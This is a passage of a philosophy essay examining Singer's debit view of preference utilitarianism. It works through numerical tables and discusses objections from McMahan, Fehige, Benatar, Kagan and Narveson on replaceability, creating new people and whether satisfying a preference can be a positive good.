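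The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defends the idea behind −F as a general doctrine, which he calls antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that a satisfied preference is then exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. So satisfying extra preferences does no good, and all that matters about preferences is that none are frustrated. The preface to *Preferences* (1998), the volume that Fehige edited with Ulla Wessels, states their shared belief that morality is essentially all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences. Singer agrees that creating and satisfying a preference has no value in itself, but he introduced his ledger to answer a question about killing, and he does not think that preferences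 are all that matters. In the third edition, he treats −F as one part of the score and combines it with preference-independent value, which is the value that something such as pleasure has whether or not anyone prefers it.

### Children and future generations in numbers

The table applies the three rules to the children in Singer's examples. To keep the comparison simple, it assumes that every child has preferences with a total strength of 100 and that the effects on everyone else cancel out. Having no child scores zero. "Not counted" means that the prior-existence view leaves the child out of the score because the child's existence depends on the decision.

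| Choice | S | F | Total view | Prior-existence view | Debit view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a fully satisfied child | 100 | 0 | 100 | Not counted | 0 |
| Create a happy child | 95 | 5 | 90 | Not counted | −5 |
| Create a miserable child | 10 | 90 | −80 | Not counted | −90 |
| Pregnant woman refuses the pill | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| Pregnant woman takes the pill | 95 | 5 | 90 | 90 | −5 |
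| Other woman conceives now | 80 | 20 | 60 | Not counted | −20 |
| Other woman waits | 95 | 5 | 90 | Not counted | −5 |

The debit view matches the asymmetry exactly for the miserable child and the fully satisfied child. It makes creating the miserable child very bad, and creating the fully satisfied child no better or worse than creating nobody. Neither of the other views gives this result. But no real child is fully satisfied, because nobody gets everything she wants. Real children are more like the happy child, whose score of −5 makes it slightly wrong to create her. Singer regards this remaining debit as a serious objection.

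The happy child's score can also represent the risk that Kazez's reader mentioned. Suppose a child will have just one preference, with a strength of 100, and there is a five per cent chance that it will be frustrated. Her expected score is 90 on the total view but −5 on the debit view, because on the debit view the chance of satisfaction adds nothing to offset the chance of frustration. Only a preference that is certain to be satisfied would be neutral on the debit view.

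On the debit view, each woman's refusal makes the outcome worse by fifteen units, so the two women act equally wrongly, as Parfit expects. The total view has the same implication, since each refusal makes the outcome worse by thirty units. The result is the same on both views because each woman will have one child whatever she does, and the total strength of that child's preferences is the same either way. So although the case counts against the prior-existence view, it gives us no reason to prefer the debit view to the total view.

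The climate case gives the same result if the number of people is the same under both policies. Suppose each generation is represented by one person with preferences of total strength 100. Under Business As Usual, the next three people each have 10 units frustrated and the ten after them each have 40, for a total debit of 430. Under Sustainability, the next three each have 12 units frustrated and the ten after them each have 25, for a total debit of 286. Sustainability is better by 144 units on the debit view and by 288 on the total view.

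Suppose the hotter climate also halves the later population, from ten people to five. The debit under Business As Usual then falls to 230, below the 286 under Sustainability, so the debit view favors Business As Usual. Yet each of those five people has more frustrated preferences than anyone would have had under Sustainability. Business As Usual has the smaller debit only because fewer people exist to have frustrated preferences. Singer's explanation of the climate case therefore depends on an unstated assumption about population size.

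### Replacing a person in numbers

To test the reply to Hart, suppose that Anna's wish to go on living has a strength of ten. We can leave out her other preferences for now. If we spare her, we satisfy the wish. If we kill her, we frustrate it, but we also create Ben, who will have preferences with a total strength of 25, all of them satisfied.

| View | Spare Anna | Kill Anna and create Ben |
|---|---|---|
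| Total view | 10 | 15 |
| Prior-existence view | 10 | −10 |
| Debit view | 0 | −10 |

On the total view, it is better to replace Anna, because Ben's 25 units more than make up for the frustration of her wish. On the prior-existence view, Ben does not count in the decision to kill her. On the debit view, he does count, but satisfying his preferences brings his part of the ledger only to zero, so the score for killing Anna would still be −10 even if we created two hundred people like him.

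The two views that favour sparing Anna differ if Ben's life will go badly. Suppose thirty units of his preferences will be frustrated. On the prior-existence view, killing Anna and creating him still scores −10, because neither his frustrations nor his satisfactions count. On the debit view, the score falls to −40. The debit view thus lets Singer treat the suffering of people we might create as a reason against creating them, without letting their happiness make up for a killing.

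Even on the total view, Ben must add at least twenty to S − F to make up for Anna's death, which turns ten satisfied units into ten frustrated ones. If Ben had only a wish to live as strong as hers, sparing her would score ten and replacing her would score zero. But in McMahan's version of Hart's challenge, an equally strong new wish is enough. That is correct if we count only S, since the score is then ten either way. Counting frustration as a loss makes replacement harder to justify, but the total view still does not rule it out, because a new person will have many wishes besides the wish to live.

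### What the image leaves open

Singer does not say whether the debit for an unsatisfied preference grows over time, as a debt may collect interest. One woman waits ten minutes to see her brother, and another waits ten years. If both reunions take place, both women score zero, because −F includes only preferences that end up frustrated. Singer seems to favour this reading. The philosopher Mark Bernstein, commenting on the chapter, asked what would be wrong with replacing him with a near copy who would have more of his preferences satisfied. Singer answered that the copy's new preferences would create only a "notional debit", which satisfying them would cancel.

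The thirst example suggests that waiting matters. If someone offered to make us thirsty and then give us water, most of us would refuse. If the thirst and the water together were neutral, we ought to be indifferent. Singer could explain the refusal by our longstanding preference not to be uncomfortable, which thirst frustrates while it lasts. But then a person can get everything she waits for and still have a debit left for the discomfort of waiting.

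Creating even the fully satisfied child is exactly neutral only if waiting for satisfaction adds no debit. Suppose that leaving a preference of strength one unsatisfied for a year adds a debit of one unit, and that she waits a month on average for each thing she wants. Her 100 units of preferences would then leave a debit of about eight units.

It is also unclear what happens to a debit when the person loses the desire. Suppose a boy longs to be an astronaut but has lost interest by the age of twenty. Nothing ever satisfied his desire, so perhaps the debit remains. Yet he would no longer welcome a space flight arranged to cancel it. If losing the desire cancels the debit instead, then a pill that removed the desire would have been as good as satisfying it. McMahan mentions this possibility in passing when he describes the frustration of a desire, on the debit view, as a permanent privation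 that might perhaps end if the person stopped having the desire.

Singer cannot allow every loss of a desire to cancel its debit. Death ends a person's wish to live along with all her other wishes. If that cancelled the debit, poisoning the sleeping woman would both create the debit and cancel it, and Singer would lose his reply to Hart. He has to say that the debit from a preference can remain after the person who had the preference no longer exists.

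Singer could distinguish the boy, who changed his mind, from the woman, who never did. If debits were cancelled only when people gave up their wishes of their own accord, the boy's debit would lapse and the woman's would remain. This rule seems reasonable, but it would need to cover harder cases. A prisoner may stop wanting to leave because he has lost hope, and it would be strange if despair cancelled his debit just as release would.

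Singer also moves between the share of a person's preferences that are frustrated and the amount. He describes the miserable child as one "most of whose preferences" we will be unable to satisfy, which is a share, but a ledger records amounts. The difference did not show in the table because every child there had preferences with the same total strength. A child who dies before she is two, however, may not have had time to want very much. Suppose her preferences come to 30 units, of which 27 are frustrated, while a woman who lives to ninety has preferences of 1,000 units, of which 950 are satisfied and 50 frustrated. If we go by amounts, creating the long and happy life is worse than creating the short and miserable one.

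If we compare the shares of their preferences that are frustrated, the child's life ranks as worse than the woman's, as most people would expect, since her share is ninety per cent and the woman's is five. But shares do not add up across people as debts do, so the ledger would need a new rule for comparing groups. Singer could instead say that a baby's desire to escape severe pain is extremely strong. That would increase the child's debit, although a happy life could still build up a larger one if it were long enough.

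Finally, Singer speaks of "debits and credits" without explaining where a credit could come from. Leslie Francis complained in her comment that he had not shown how the debit view works, since a utilitarian must surely allow greater credits to override debits. Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. If he meant credits from preferences, he may have been thinking of satisfying other people's existing preferences. Suppose that killing Anna were the only way to satisfy such preferences with a total strength of thirty. Sparing her would leave a debit of thirty, and killing her would leave a debit of ten, so the debit view does not forbid every killing. But satisfying the other people's preferences only removes existing debits. As long as −F is the whole score, nothing can raise the balance above zero, however well people's lives go.

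## Whether satisfying a new preference can be a positive good

Singer relies on a few examples, such as the appetite before dinner and the thirst that nobody would choose, to argue that satisfying a new preference can at best bring the balance back to zero. His argument works only if every new desire either serves an older one, as the appetite does, or is a kind of lack, as thirst is, but some desires seem to fit neither description.

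Whether satisfying a new preference is a positive good may depend on the kind of preference. Suppose that at thirty, a woman who has never cared about music hears her neighbour practising the cello. She wants to learn, and she plays for the next forty years. She lacked nothing before, and she did not take up the cello to get something else. Most people would still say that her life went better because she came to want this and got it. The friend in Kazez's example who acquires a craving for marshmallows seems to gain nothing comparable.

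### Conditional and categorical desires

McMahan borrows a distinction between conditional and categorical desires from the English philosopher Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973). Satisfying a conditional desire matters only if the person who has it will still be alive. For example, a man with a dental appointment next week wants the anaesthetic to work. If he dies tonight, it no longer matters whether it would have worked, and the prospect of a painless filling gives him no reason to live until next week. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living in order to satisfy it. For example, the same man may want to finish a book he is writing or see his daughter grow up.

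One way to tell them apart is to imagine someone who is seriously wondering whether to go on living. Telling him that there will be plenty of water would be no use, but reminding him of the book might help.

In *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of a 2015 collection with the same title, the philosopher Jeff Sebo defines categorical desires a little differently, as desires that are not conditional on being alive. Someone might want a forest to survive whether or not she lives to see it. Her desire meets Sebo's definition, but it gives her a reason to live only if she can do something for the forest. McMahan's argument is easiest to follow with desires that meet both definitions, such as the wish to finish the book.

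McMahan accepts that the debit view is right about purely conditional desires, because satisfying them only keeps us from being badly off. But he thinks Singer mistakenly extends this feature to all desires. He notes that even thirst is not always purely conditional, since a drink can be intensely pleasant to someone who is dehydrated enough.

The distinction causes some trouble for Singer's reply to Hart. If a thirsty animal dies, it no longer needs water, so its death probably leaves no debit for the water it never drank. This may also be the best answer to Gruen's cow example, if the cow wanted the greener grass only to eat while she was alive. A person's death leaves a debit because she had plans that gave her a reason to live. Singer therefore needs categorical desires to explain why killing her is wrong, though he used a conditional desire to show that satisfaction never leaves a credit.

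Philosophers also disagree about who has categorical desires. Sebo describes a debate in which Christopher Belshaw argues that death harms only beings with categorical desires, and that cows have none. Belshaw allows that elephants, chimpanzees, cetaceans and some birds may grasp the future much as we do. Ben Bradley disagrees on both points. He argues that cows have categorical desires, and that death could still harm a being without any. If Bradley is right about cows, McMahan's objection to the debit view concerns far more beings than humans and a few intelligent animals.

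### A life that never rises above zero

McMahan's main argument starts from the fact that we begin life with no desires. We first acquire conditional desires, such as hunger, and develop categorical desires only as our minds mature. On the debit view, satisfying any of these desires only cancels a lack. The table applies this view to the life of a woman who gets nearly everything she wants. It lists only a few of her desires, with the strength of each in brackets.

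| Age | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her life begins, without desires | 0 |
| 1 | She becomes hungry (5) | −5 |
| 1 | She eats | 0 |
| 20 | She starts to want to be a doctor (40) | −40 |
| 30 | She qualifies | 0 |
| 31 | She starts to want a child (50) | −50 |
| 33 | Her daughter arrives | 0 |
| 60 | She starts to want to see Antarctica (10) | −10 |
| 85 | She dies without having gone | −10 |

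On the debit view, a woman who at thirty-three has the career and the child she longed for has the same balance as when she wanted nothing. Her balance is below zero for much of her life and never rises above it. McMahan argues that, on this view, if satisfying preferences were the only thing that could make a life good, we could be badly off or in a neutral state but never well off, and no one's life could be worth living. He concludes that any plausible preference utilitarianism must treat developing and satisfying a categorical desire as a positive good for the person who has it.

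Someone could defend Singer by pointing out that the woman does gain when she qualifies as a doctor, since going from −40 to zero is as large an improvement as going from zero to 40. This is true, but a man who breaks his leg also gains a great deal by recovering, and we would not say that the accident and the recovery together had made his life good. To say that the woman's career made her life good, we have to compare her with how she would have been if she had never wanted to be a doctor, and on the debit view she is no better off than that.

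A defender could also accept McMahan's conclusion, as Fehige's antifrustrationism requires. Against someone like Fehige, McMahan can only reply that the conclusion is very hard to believe. But Singer cannot accept the conclusion, because he thinks that a really good life is better than no life.

### New desires that serve older ones

Singer's own explanation of why we welcome some new desires suggests a different defence. Perhaps the cellist had wanted an interesting life since she was a girl, or had always hoped to find something she could become good at. On this account the cello made her life better by satisfying that longstanding wish, just as the walk before dinner helped a man enjoy his evening.

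McMahan replies that appealing to such wishes leaves the theory without content. On the debit view, a good life can only be one in which a person satisfies the first-order desires (desires for particular things) she already has. If the cellist wants "a good life" in this sense, her wish gives her no reason to welcome a desire to play the cello. If she means a life with new interests, the defender relies on some other idea of what is good for her. McMahan adds that it would be odd for her to want new desires if satisfying them would do her no good and she might fail to satisfy them.

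This seems right about the wish for a good life, since we can't tell what would satisfy that wish until we know what makes a life good. It is less convincing about a plain wish for new interests. Preference utilitarians don't usually ask people to justify what they want. If the cellist just wants to take up something new, doing so satisfies a preference, and a preference utilitarian can count that without saying that new interests are good in themselves.

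But even if she has this wish, it can't bring her balance above zero. The wish for new interests was once new too, and it opened a debit when it began. Taking up the cello helps to cancel that debit. If the wish for new interests in turn satisfied a still older wish, it only helped to cancel the older wish's debit. If we go back far enough, we reach the baby with no desires, whose first desires couldn't satisfy any older ones. An older desire can therefore explain why an adult is right to welcome a new one, but not how anyone comes to be well off.

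The defence also has strange implications for people who have got what they wanted. McMahan observes that we are constantly satisfying our categorical desires, so we need new ones for our lives to keep going well. Suppose a man of sixty has built his house, seen his children settled and published his book, and now has no particular ambitions. If nothing else counts, the debit view implies that he can do no better than stay as he is, because any new ambition might end in frustration. A friend who encouraged him to take up beekeeping would expose him to a risk with no possible gain, unless he already had some want that beekeeping would serve. Most of us would think the friend was doing him a kindness even if he had no such want.

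The debit view looks better when new desires replace old ones. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person give up their most important goals, their career and the people they love, but would give them more satisfaction over their lifetime. The essay suggests that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would prefer not to. Suppose a man has 100 units of preferences and will satisfy 90. The pill would replace them with 300 units of new preferences, all of which he would satisfy. If we count his abandoned preferences as frustrated, satisfaction minus frustration (S − F) is 80 without the pill and 200 with it, so he should take it. If only frustration counts (−F), the pill takes him from −10 to −100, and no amount of new satisfaction could make up for that.

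McMahan can reject the pill too. He holds that new categorical desires improve a person's life only if she keeps a high degree of psychological continuity, with close connections between her earlier and later selves, such as memories, aims and character. Otherwise she would have less reason to care, for her own sake, about what happens later. The cellist keeps her friends, her work and her other plans when she takes up music, but the man would lose nearly everything that connects him to the person enjoying the 300 units. So we can refuse the pill without denying that the cello was good for her. The pill is a problem for someone who simply adds up satisfactions across a life, which McMahan does not do.

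### Wanting as part of happiness

The idea that desire is a kind of lack is much older than Singer's debit view. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that all desire arises from want and is therefore a form of suffering. In his view, satisfaction ends the suffering only until another desire or boredom sets in. Singer mentions Schopenhauer when discussing the debit view, and McMahan answers with a passage from Bertrand Russell's *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930).

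Russell thought that human beings, like other animals, are adapted to a certain amount of struggle, so a man rich enough to gratify every whim without effort lacks something he needs to be happy. If the man is philosophical, he concludes that human life is wretched, because he has everything he wants and is still unhappy. Russell thought the man overlooked that being without some of the things we want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

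McMahan concludes from this that striving for something can be good for us in addition to getting it, and that we need new desires to go on striving. He also thinks Russell's observation counts directly against the claim that an unsatisfied desire is just a privation. The ten years that the doctor in the table spent at −40 may have been among the best of her life.

The strength of Russell's objection depends on whether a debit grows while it remains open, which Singer leaves unsettled. If it does, her ten years of training count heavily against her life, and the objection is strong. If only desires that end up frustrated leave a debit, those years do not count against her life, and Singer can agree with Russell that they were happy.

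A defender of the debit view can also reply that a mountaineer wants to climb the mountain, not just to be at the summit, which is why she would usually turn down a helicopter ride. She is getting part of what she wants all the way up, unlike a thirsty person waiting for water. This explains why the climb is not a privation, but on the debit view the climb still leaves her no better off than if she had never wanted to climb anything. Russell, however, was writing about happiness. If the climb is good because she enjoys it, a hedonistic utilitarian can explain its value without counting satisfied preferences as a good.

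### Pleasure as the source of the positive value

Singer's best defence, then, may be that the ledger records only part of what matters. On this defence, satisfying the cellist's preference only cancels a debit, but the forty years of pleasure she gets from playing are a separate good. McMahan leaves room for this, since he says that the debit view rules out well-being only if nothing in our lives has value independent of our preferences.

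Persson remarked that Singer's talk of a desirable experience sounded like classical utilitarianism. If new desires are worth having because of the experiences they lead to, then the good comes from the experiences, and Singer's original ledger has no place for that good. In the third edition, Singer recognised preference-independent value alongside the debits. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, calls this combination awkward and grants that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties" it gets him into. He declines to answer his critics in detail and leaves that to younger philosophers.

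If pleasure supplies all the positive value, the score for a life is its pleasure minus its pain, minus F. This combined formula gives a sensible answer for some desires. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that wanting and liking appear to depend on different brain systems, so someone may crave a thing without enjoying it. Suppose a drug gives a man a craving of strength ten every morning, and he always satisfies it but gets no pleasure from doing so. Under S − F, he gains 3,650 units a year. Under the combined formula he gains nothing, which is much easier to believe. McMahan can also say that he gains nothing, provided the craving gives him no reason to go on living.

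The formula gives a less plausible result for another of Tomasik's examples, a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Suppose he discovered the calling only recently, his preference for pursuing it has a strength of thirty, and the fast satisfies it completely. He suffers eight units of hunger and gets three units of pleasure from his devotions. The satisfied preference contributes nothing, so he ends up at −5 and would have been better off never finding his calling. The monk would disagree. Singer could reply that conscious states other than pleasure may be valuable in themselves, and that devotion might be one of them. But then he would have to say which states these are without referring to what the monk wants.

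In his comment on Singer's chapter, Bernstein suggested that satisfying a preference is good only if the preference deserves to be satisfied, and that satisfying an unworthy one benefits neither the person nor the world. The monk's calling might deserve to be satisfied, but the addict's craving for a drug, or a craving for marshmallows, would not. Bernstein admitted that this gives up the hope of explaining what is good in terms of what people happen to want. That hope is much of the appeal of preference utilitarianism, so his suggestion is closer to a rival theory than to a revision.

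### From existing people to new ones

McMahan then argues that if it is a positive good when an existing person develops and satisfies a categorical desire, it should also be a positive good when we create someone who will do so. This does not follow automatically, because the cellist already existed and could benefit from hearing the music, whereas if parents decide not to have a child, there is no one who misses out.

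McMahan says Singer could stop at this point by applying the prior-existence view to preferences. New satisfied desires could then make a life better but would give us no reason to create one. He agrees with Singer that preferences alone cannot support this position, because the case of the miserable child counts against it.

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, takes the opposite approach in "Singer on Killing Animals", a chapter of the collection Sebo reviewed. According to Sebo, Kagan finds the total view, with its symmetrical treatment of pleasure and pain, more plausible than its rivals, all things considered. Kagan accepts that, on this view, animals without future-directed interests are replaceable, and he argues that preference utilitarians can accept this without holding that persons are replaceable. Zuolo refers readers to the chapter for an account of the ambiguity in Singer's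 third-edition arguments.

Kagan's position shows that someone can reject the prior-existence view and still resist the replacement of persons. But even if we treat pleasure and pain symmetrically, we still have to decide how to treat preferences. If we treat satisfaction and frustration symmetrically too, we get S − F, and Ben's satisfied wants could make up for Anna's death. A preference utilitarian who wants to avoid this has to explain why satisfied preferences do not add up as pleasures do. The debit view offers an explanation, but it implies that the cellist gained nothing from her new desire except pleasure and the satisfaction of older wants.

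At the end of his essay, McMahan suggests how Singer could avoid that consequence. Satisfying a preference would be a positive good, but we would have a reason to do it only for the sake of those who exist or will exist anyway. Pleasure and pain would count wherever they occurred, so the miserable child's pain would be a reason not to create her, and Singer would no longer need the ledger to explain that half of the asymmetry.

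The debit view would still differ from McMahan's proposal about a child who will be cheerful all her life but whose main ambitions will fail without her ever finding out. On McMahan's proposal, her failed ambitions are no reason against creating her, whereas on the debit view they count fully against it. This does not obviously favour the debit view, since few people would think her parents had done anything wrong.

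## The debit that even a very good life leaves

A child whose main ambitions all fail leaves an unusually large debit, but hardly anyone leaves none. People die with places unvisited and quarrels unresolved, and most of them wanted to live a little longer. This is why the happy child in the earlier table scored −5 and why, on the debit view, creating her is wrong, other things being equal. Singer raises this objection himself in the second and third editions of his book, and he accepts its implication that if even the best life anyone can realistically hope for ends in debit, it would have been better if none of us had ever existed.

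The words "other things being equal" mean that most actual parents can still be justified in having children. Suppose a couple's wish for a child has a strength of 40 and their daughter will leave a remaining debit of 5. Having her cancels 40 units of debit and adds 5, a net reduction of 35. But the case for having her then rests entirely on what her parents want, because her own life, however happy, only counts against it.

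To see what happens without such wishes, Singer adds a third policy to his climate example in *Practical Ethics*. Under Party & Go, people use even more energy than under Business As Usual, and then everyone is sterilised so that nobody is left to suffer from the hotter climate. Singer supposes, implausibly, that everyone agrees to this, that no one minds being the last generation, and that animals are no worse off. With the figures used earlier, future generations leave a debit of 430 under Business As Usual and 286 under Sustainability. Under Party & Go there are no future generations, so they leave no debit, and the people now alive also have a better time. On the debit view, Party & Go is therefore the best of the three policies.

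Singer compares this conclusion with Schopenhauer's pessimism and with some strands of Buddhist thought, in which the best we can hope for is release from repeated birth and death. He also mentions the South African philosopher David Benatar, whose book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence harms people in a way that their good experiences do not make up for. In an argument that resembles the debit view, Benatar claims that an unfulfilled desire is a state of dissatisfaction, that we spend most of our lives in such states, and that our occasional satisfactions are not enough to outweigh them.

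Benatar counts the time we spend waiting for our desires to be satisfied, whereas Singer's objection depends only on the desires that we never satisfy. Someone who eventually got everything she wanted, after years of waiting, would have no remaining debit, but Benatar could still say that she had spent most of her life dissatisfied. Singer therefore has the easier problem, because he has to deal only with the debit that remains at the end. He tried three ways of doing so.

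### A minimum level of satisfaction

In the second edition (1993), Singer wrote that because of this objection the moral ledger "will not do" as it stands. He thought we might save it by adding a rule that sets a level of satisfaction, below complete satisfaction, that is enough to overcome the debit we open by creating someone. He suggested that this might be the level at which a life stops being worth living from the point of view of the person living it.

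Singer gave no figure, so suppose the level is 80 per cent. He also did not say whether a life below that level leaves its full debit or only the shortfall. The table shows both versions for children who each have preferences with a total strength of 100.

| Child | Satisfied | Plain ledger | Full debit if below 80 | Only the shortfall below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy child | 95 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
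| Child with the defect | 80 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly less lucky child | 79 | −21 | −21 | −1 |
| Miserable child | 10 | −90 | −90 | −70 |

Both versions do what Singer wanted. Creating the happy child is now neutral, and creating the miserable child is still very bad, so the ledger matches the asymmetry for real children as well as for an imaginary child who gets everything. Oddly, in the version with the full debit, losing one unit of satisfaction, from 80 to 79, changes the score by 21. Counting only the shortfall avoids this jump.

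Neither version helps with the two women, however. The child with the defect and the child her mother could have had by waiting both score zero, so the ledger no longer gives the woman a reason to wait. A higher threshold would separate the two children, but Singer suggested putting it at the level where lives stop being worth living, and he stipulates that the child with the defect has a life worth living. The people who will live under Business As Usual are also above that level. Cancelling the debit of every life worth living therefore removes Singer's explanation of why we should choose better lives over worse ones.

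We could give credit to lives above the threshold, so that a child's score is the amount satisfied minus 80. The child of the woman who waits then scores 15 instead of zero. But the happy child also scores 15, which makes her happiness a reason to create her, and the ledger was meant to explain why it isn't. A defender might say instead that creating either child is no worse than creating nobody, although creating one is still better than creating the other. Many people may think this, but it can't be derived from a ledger, because two balances of zero are equal.

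Singer admitted that the minimum level "seems a little ad hoc", though he thought a plausible version of preference utilitarianism might have room for it. A rule is ad hoc if its only justification is that it avoids an unwelcome result, and the examples of thirst and appetite give no reason to ignore the first twenty units of frustration. The woman who never gets to Antarctica wanted to go just as much even if the rest of her life went well. Singer's suggestion about where to put the threshold gives it some independent basis, but it relies on people's judgements about whether their lives as a whole are worth living. Someone with half her preferences satisfied might judge that her life is worth living, while someone with 90 per cent satisfied might disagree about her own. If we trust these judgements, it isn't clear why we need to add up preferences at all.

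### Life as a journey

In 1993 Singer also suggested an alternative to the ledger. He borrowed Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage" and proposed that we think of the lives of self-aware beings as difficult journeys, in which people invest hope, time and effort to reach particular goals.

As an example, Singer imagines that he has always loved high mountains and is thinking of trekking to Thyangboche Monastery in Nepal, near Mount Everest. If the Nepalese government bans tourism while he is still only thinking about the trip, he will be a little disappointed. He will be much more disappointed if he has already arranged time off work and bought a non-refundable plane ticket, or if he has walked most of the way before someone stops him.

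Deciding not to have a child is like preventing a journey from getting under way. It is not seriously wrong in itself, because no traveller has made plans. As a person sets goals and works towards them, it becomes worse to end the journey early. Near the end of life it may become less bad again, because she has done most of what she was going to do. On this model, the death of a medical student in her final year is more tragic than that of a newborn, and perhaps than that of a retired doctor of ninety.

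The journey model also fits the cases about creating people. Creating a miserable child is like sending someone on a journey that is bound to end in disappointment. Each of the two women sends out a traveller with worse prospects than another she could have sent, so their choices are equally wrong. Singer adds that none of this obliges us to create more people.

The remaining debit looks less troubling here because we judge a journey as a whole. A trekker who reaches the monastery and finds Everest hidden by cloud has missed something he wanted, but we would not conclude that he should have stayed at home. The ledger leaves out this overall judgement and counts the missed view only as a debit.

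We still need a minimum level of success below which it would be wrong to send someone on a journey. Such a level seems more natural for journeys, which people do judge as wholes, but Singer doesn't say where it lies. The model also doesn't explain the asymmetry. If a journey that is bound to fail is a reason not to send anyone, we would expect a journey that will probably succeed to be some reason to send someone. Singer denies that there is an obligation to do so, and the metaphor is compatible with his denial but doesn't justify it.

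The journey model also has difficulty explaining what goes wrong when a journey ends early. In the Nepal example, Singer measures the loss by how disappointed the traveller will be. The woman who is poisoned in her sleep is never disappointed, so to cover her case the model has to treat wasted effort as bad even when nobody feels the waste. Many people think it is, but an economist would say the price of the plane ticket is gone whatever happens and should not affect what we do next. Suppose one student is about to start medical school and another is about to finish, and both want equally strongly to become doctors. If both die, the debits for this wish are equal in the ledger, but on the journey model the second death is worse because of the years of work behind it.

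Singer warned readers not to take either model too literally. He said the ledger with a minimum level and the journey are both metaphors that at best suggest ways of thinking about when beings are replaceable, and that fully satisfactory answers had yet to be found. This seems right, because someone who already knows what to say about a case can usually express it with either metaphor, but neither gives a rule for working out the answer to a new case.

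In the third edition, Singer does not use either of them to answer the objection. He keeps part of the journey metaphor at the end of his chapter on killing animals, where he agrees with the philosophers Gary Varner and Roger Scruton that the more people think of their lives as unfinished stories, the more they have to lose by dying.

### Three universes

In the third edition, Singer returns to the plain ledger, but this time he compares imaginary universes to look for something good enough to outweigh the debit.

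The Nonsentient Universe never contains any being that can feel. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who lead rich lives. They enjoy love and friendship, bring up children, do work that matters to them, and write music as good as Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many kinds of suffering. But they are mortal, and they can't satisfy all their desires. In the Happy Sheep Universe, the only beings that can feel are sheep. They have plenty of grass, and they die quickly and without suffering once their lambs have grown up.

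In *The Empty Universe*, Kazez ranks the three universes. If every satisfied preference is a positive good, the Peopled Universe is best, because people have far more preferences to satisfy than sheep do. On the debit view, the Nonsentient Universe is best, because it is the only one without debits. The sheep probably come second, since they want little beyond the grass in front of them and so die with few preferences unsatisfied. The people come last because they have plans that are left unfinished when they die.

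Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe and the Happy Sheep Universe are both better than the Nonsentient Universe. He doesn't think we can show this by imagining ourselves as the people who would exist, for the same reason he rejected Hare's argument about being glad to be alive. So he distinguishes two kinds of value. Preference-dependent value, which the ledger tracks, is tied to the preferences of particular beings. Singer thinks we mean preference-independent value when we call the Peopled Universe better.

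He does not settle what has this second kind of value. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that only desirable states of consciousness are good for their own sake, and he took these to be pleasure. Singer thinks we could also include love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. The choice affects how the sheep compare with the people. A hedonistic utilitarian has to prefer the sheep whenever they have the larger surplus of pleasure over pain, unless she thinks, like John Stuart Mill, that human pleasures are of a higher kind. If knowledge and friendship also count, the people have goods that the sheep mostly lack. Kazez suggested to one of her readers that just having certain preferences, such as a preference about who should be president, might add something good to a life even if the preferred candidate loses.

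Leslie Francis worried that finding intrinsic value in new lives would make the population problem worse. In *Comments on* (2011), the National Humanities Center's online discussion of his chapter, Singer answered that this depends on what has intrinsic value. If the most valuable thing in the world were experiencing solitude in a vast wilderness, we would presumably want fewer people.

Singer also limits his claim about the Peopled Universe, saying only that if life were really good for everyone, that would be better than no life at all. He points out that our own universe is different and may contain more misery than happiness. Philosophy News' *Make the World a Better Place* quotes a June 2010 New York Times column in which he had asked a harder question, whether a world like ours is better than one with no sentient beings. The difference matters for Party & Go because the people that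 policy would prevent from existing would live in our world. Preference-independent value therefore gives us a reason to reject the policy only if their lives would contain enough of it.

### Could the empty universe be just as good?

Some people have told Singer that the Nonsentient Universe can't be compared with the others, because without anyone in it there is nothing for ethics to assess. He answers with a Hellish Universe, whose only inhabitants are small children who suffer agonising pain for several years and then die. The same people agree that this is worse than the Nonsentient Universe, so they can compare the two. Singer also imagines a series of universes with less and less conscious life in them. The last one before the Nonsentient Universe contains a single shrimp that has one brief flash of consciousness and dies. It would be very odd if we could compare the Peopled Universe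 with the shrimp's universe but not with the Nonsentient Universe.

This is a good reply to the claim that we can't compare the universes, but it does not show that the Peopled Universe is better. Someone could agree that the Hellish Universe is worse than nothing and still hold that happy lives are no improvement on nothing. Singer grants that a preference utilitarian could say this and call the Nonsentient Universe just as good as the Peopled Universe. Such a utilitarian could say that we are reluctant to agree because we evolved an instinct to reproduce and look after our offspring.

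On the plain ledger, though, the Peopled Universe is worse than the empty one, because its inhabitants have some unsatisfied desires. To call the two equally good, the preference utilitarian would need something like the minimum level that Singer had called ad hoc. The appeal to evolution also seems incomplete. An instinct to care for our own children might explain why we favour a universe full of people, but it is less obvious why it should make us favour one full of sheep. Singer has no further argument for his own judgement, and he says it is hard to find one about values this basic that would persuade someone who disagrees.

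### Narveson's objection

Jan Narveson, who was neutral about making happy people, rejected the second kind of value. Commenting on Singer's chapter, he wrote that there is no "value independent of preferences". He thought that people who prefer an empty universe to one full of interesting people have weird and rather misanthropic preferences, but are entitled to them as long as they do not become violent. Narveson sees morality as a set of understandings between people who can do things for each other. Since future people can do nothing for us, he sees our concern for them as a matter of what people alive now happen to want.

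Singer replied that Narveson had confused a political right with a philosophical justification. He used climate change as his example because Narveson had also doubted that the evidence supported doing anything expensive about it. Narveson has every right to say that there is no strong evidence that our emissions will change the climate, Singer argued, but he is wrong about the facts. Likewise, people are free to claim that a world is no worse if billions of its animals suffer greatly than if very few do, but the philosophical question is whether they are wrong. Singer said this question was too big to answer there and referred readers to *On What Matters*, where Parfit argues that they are.

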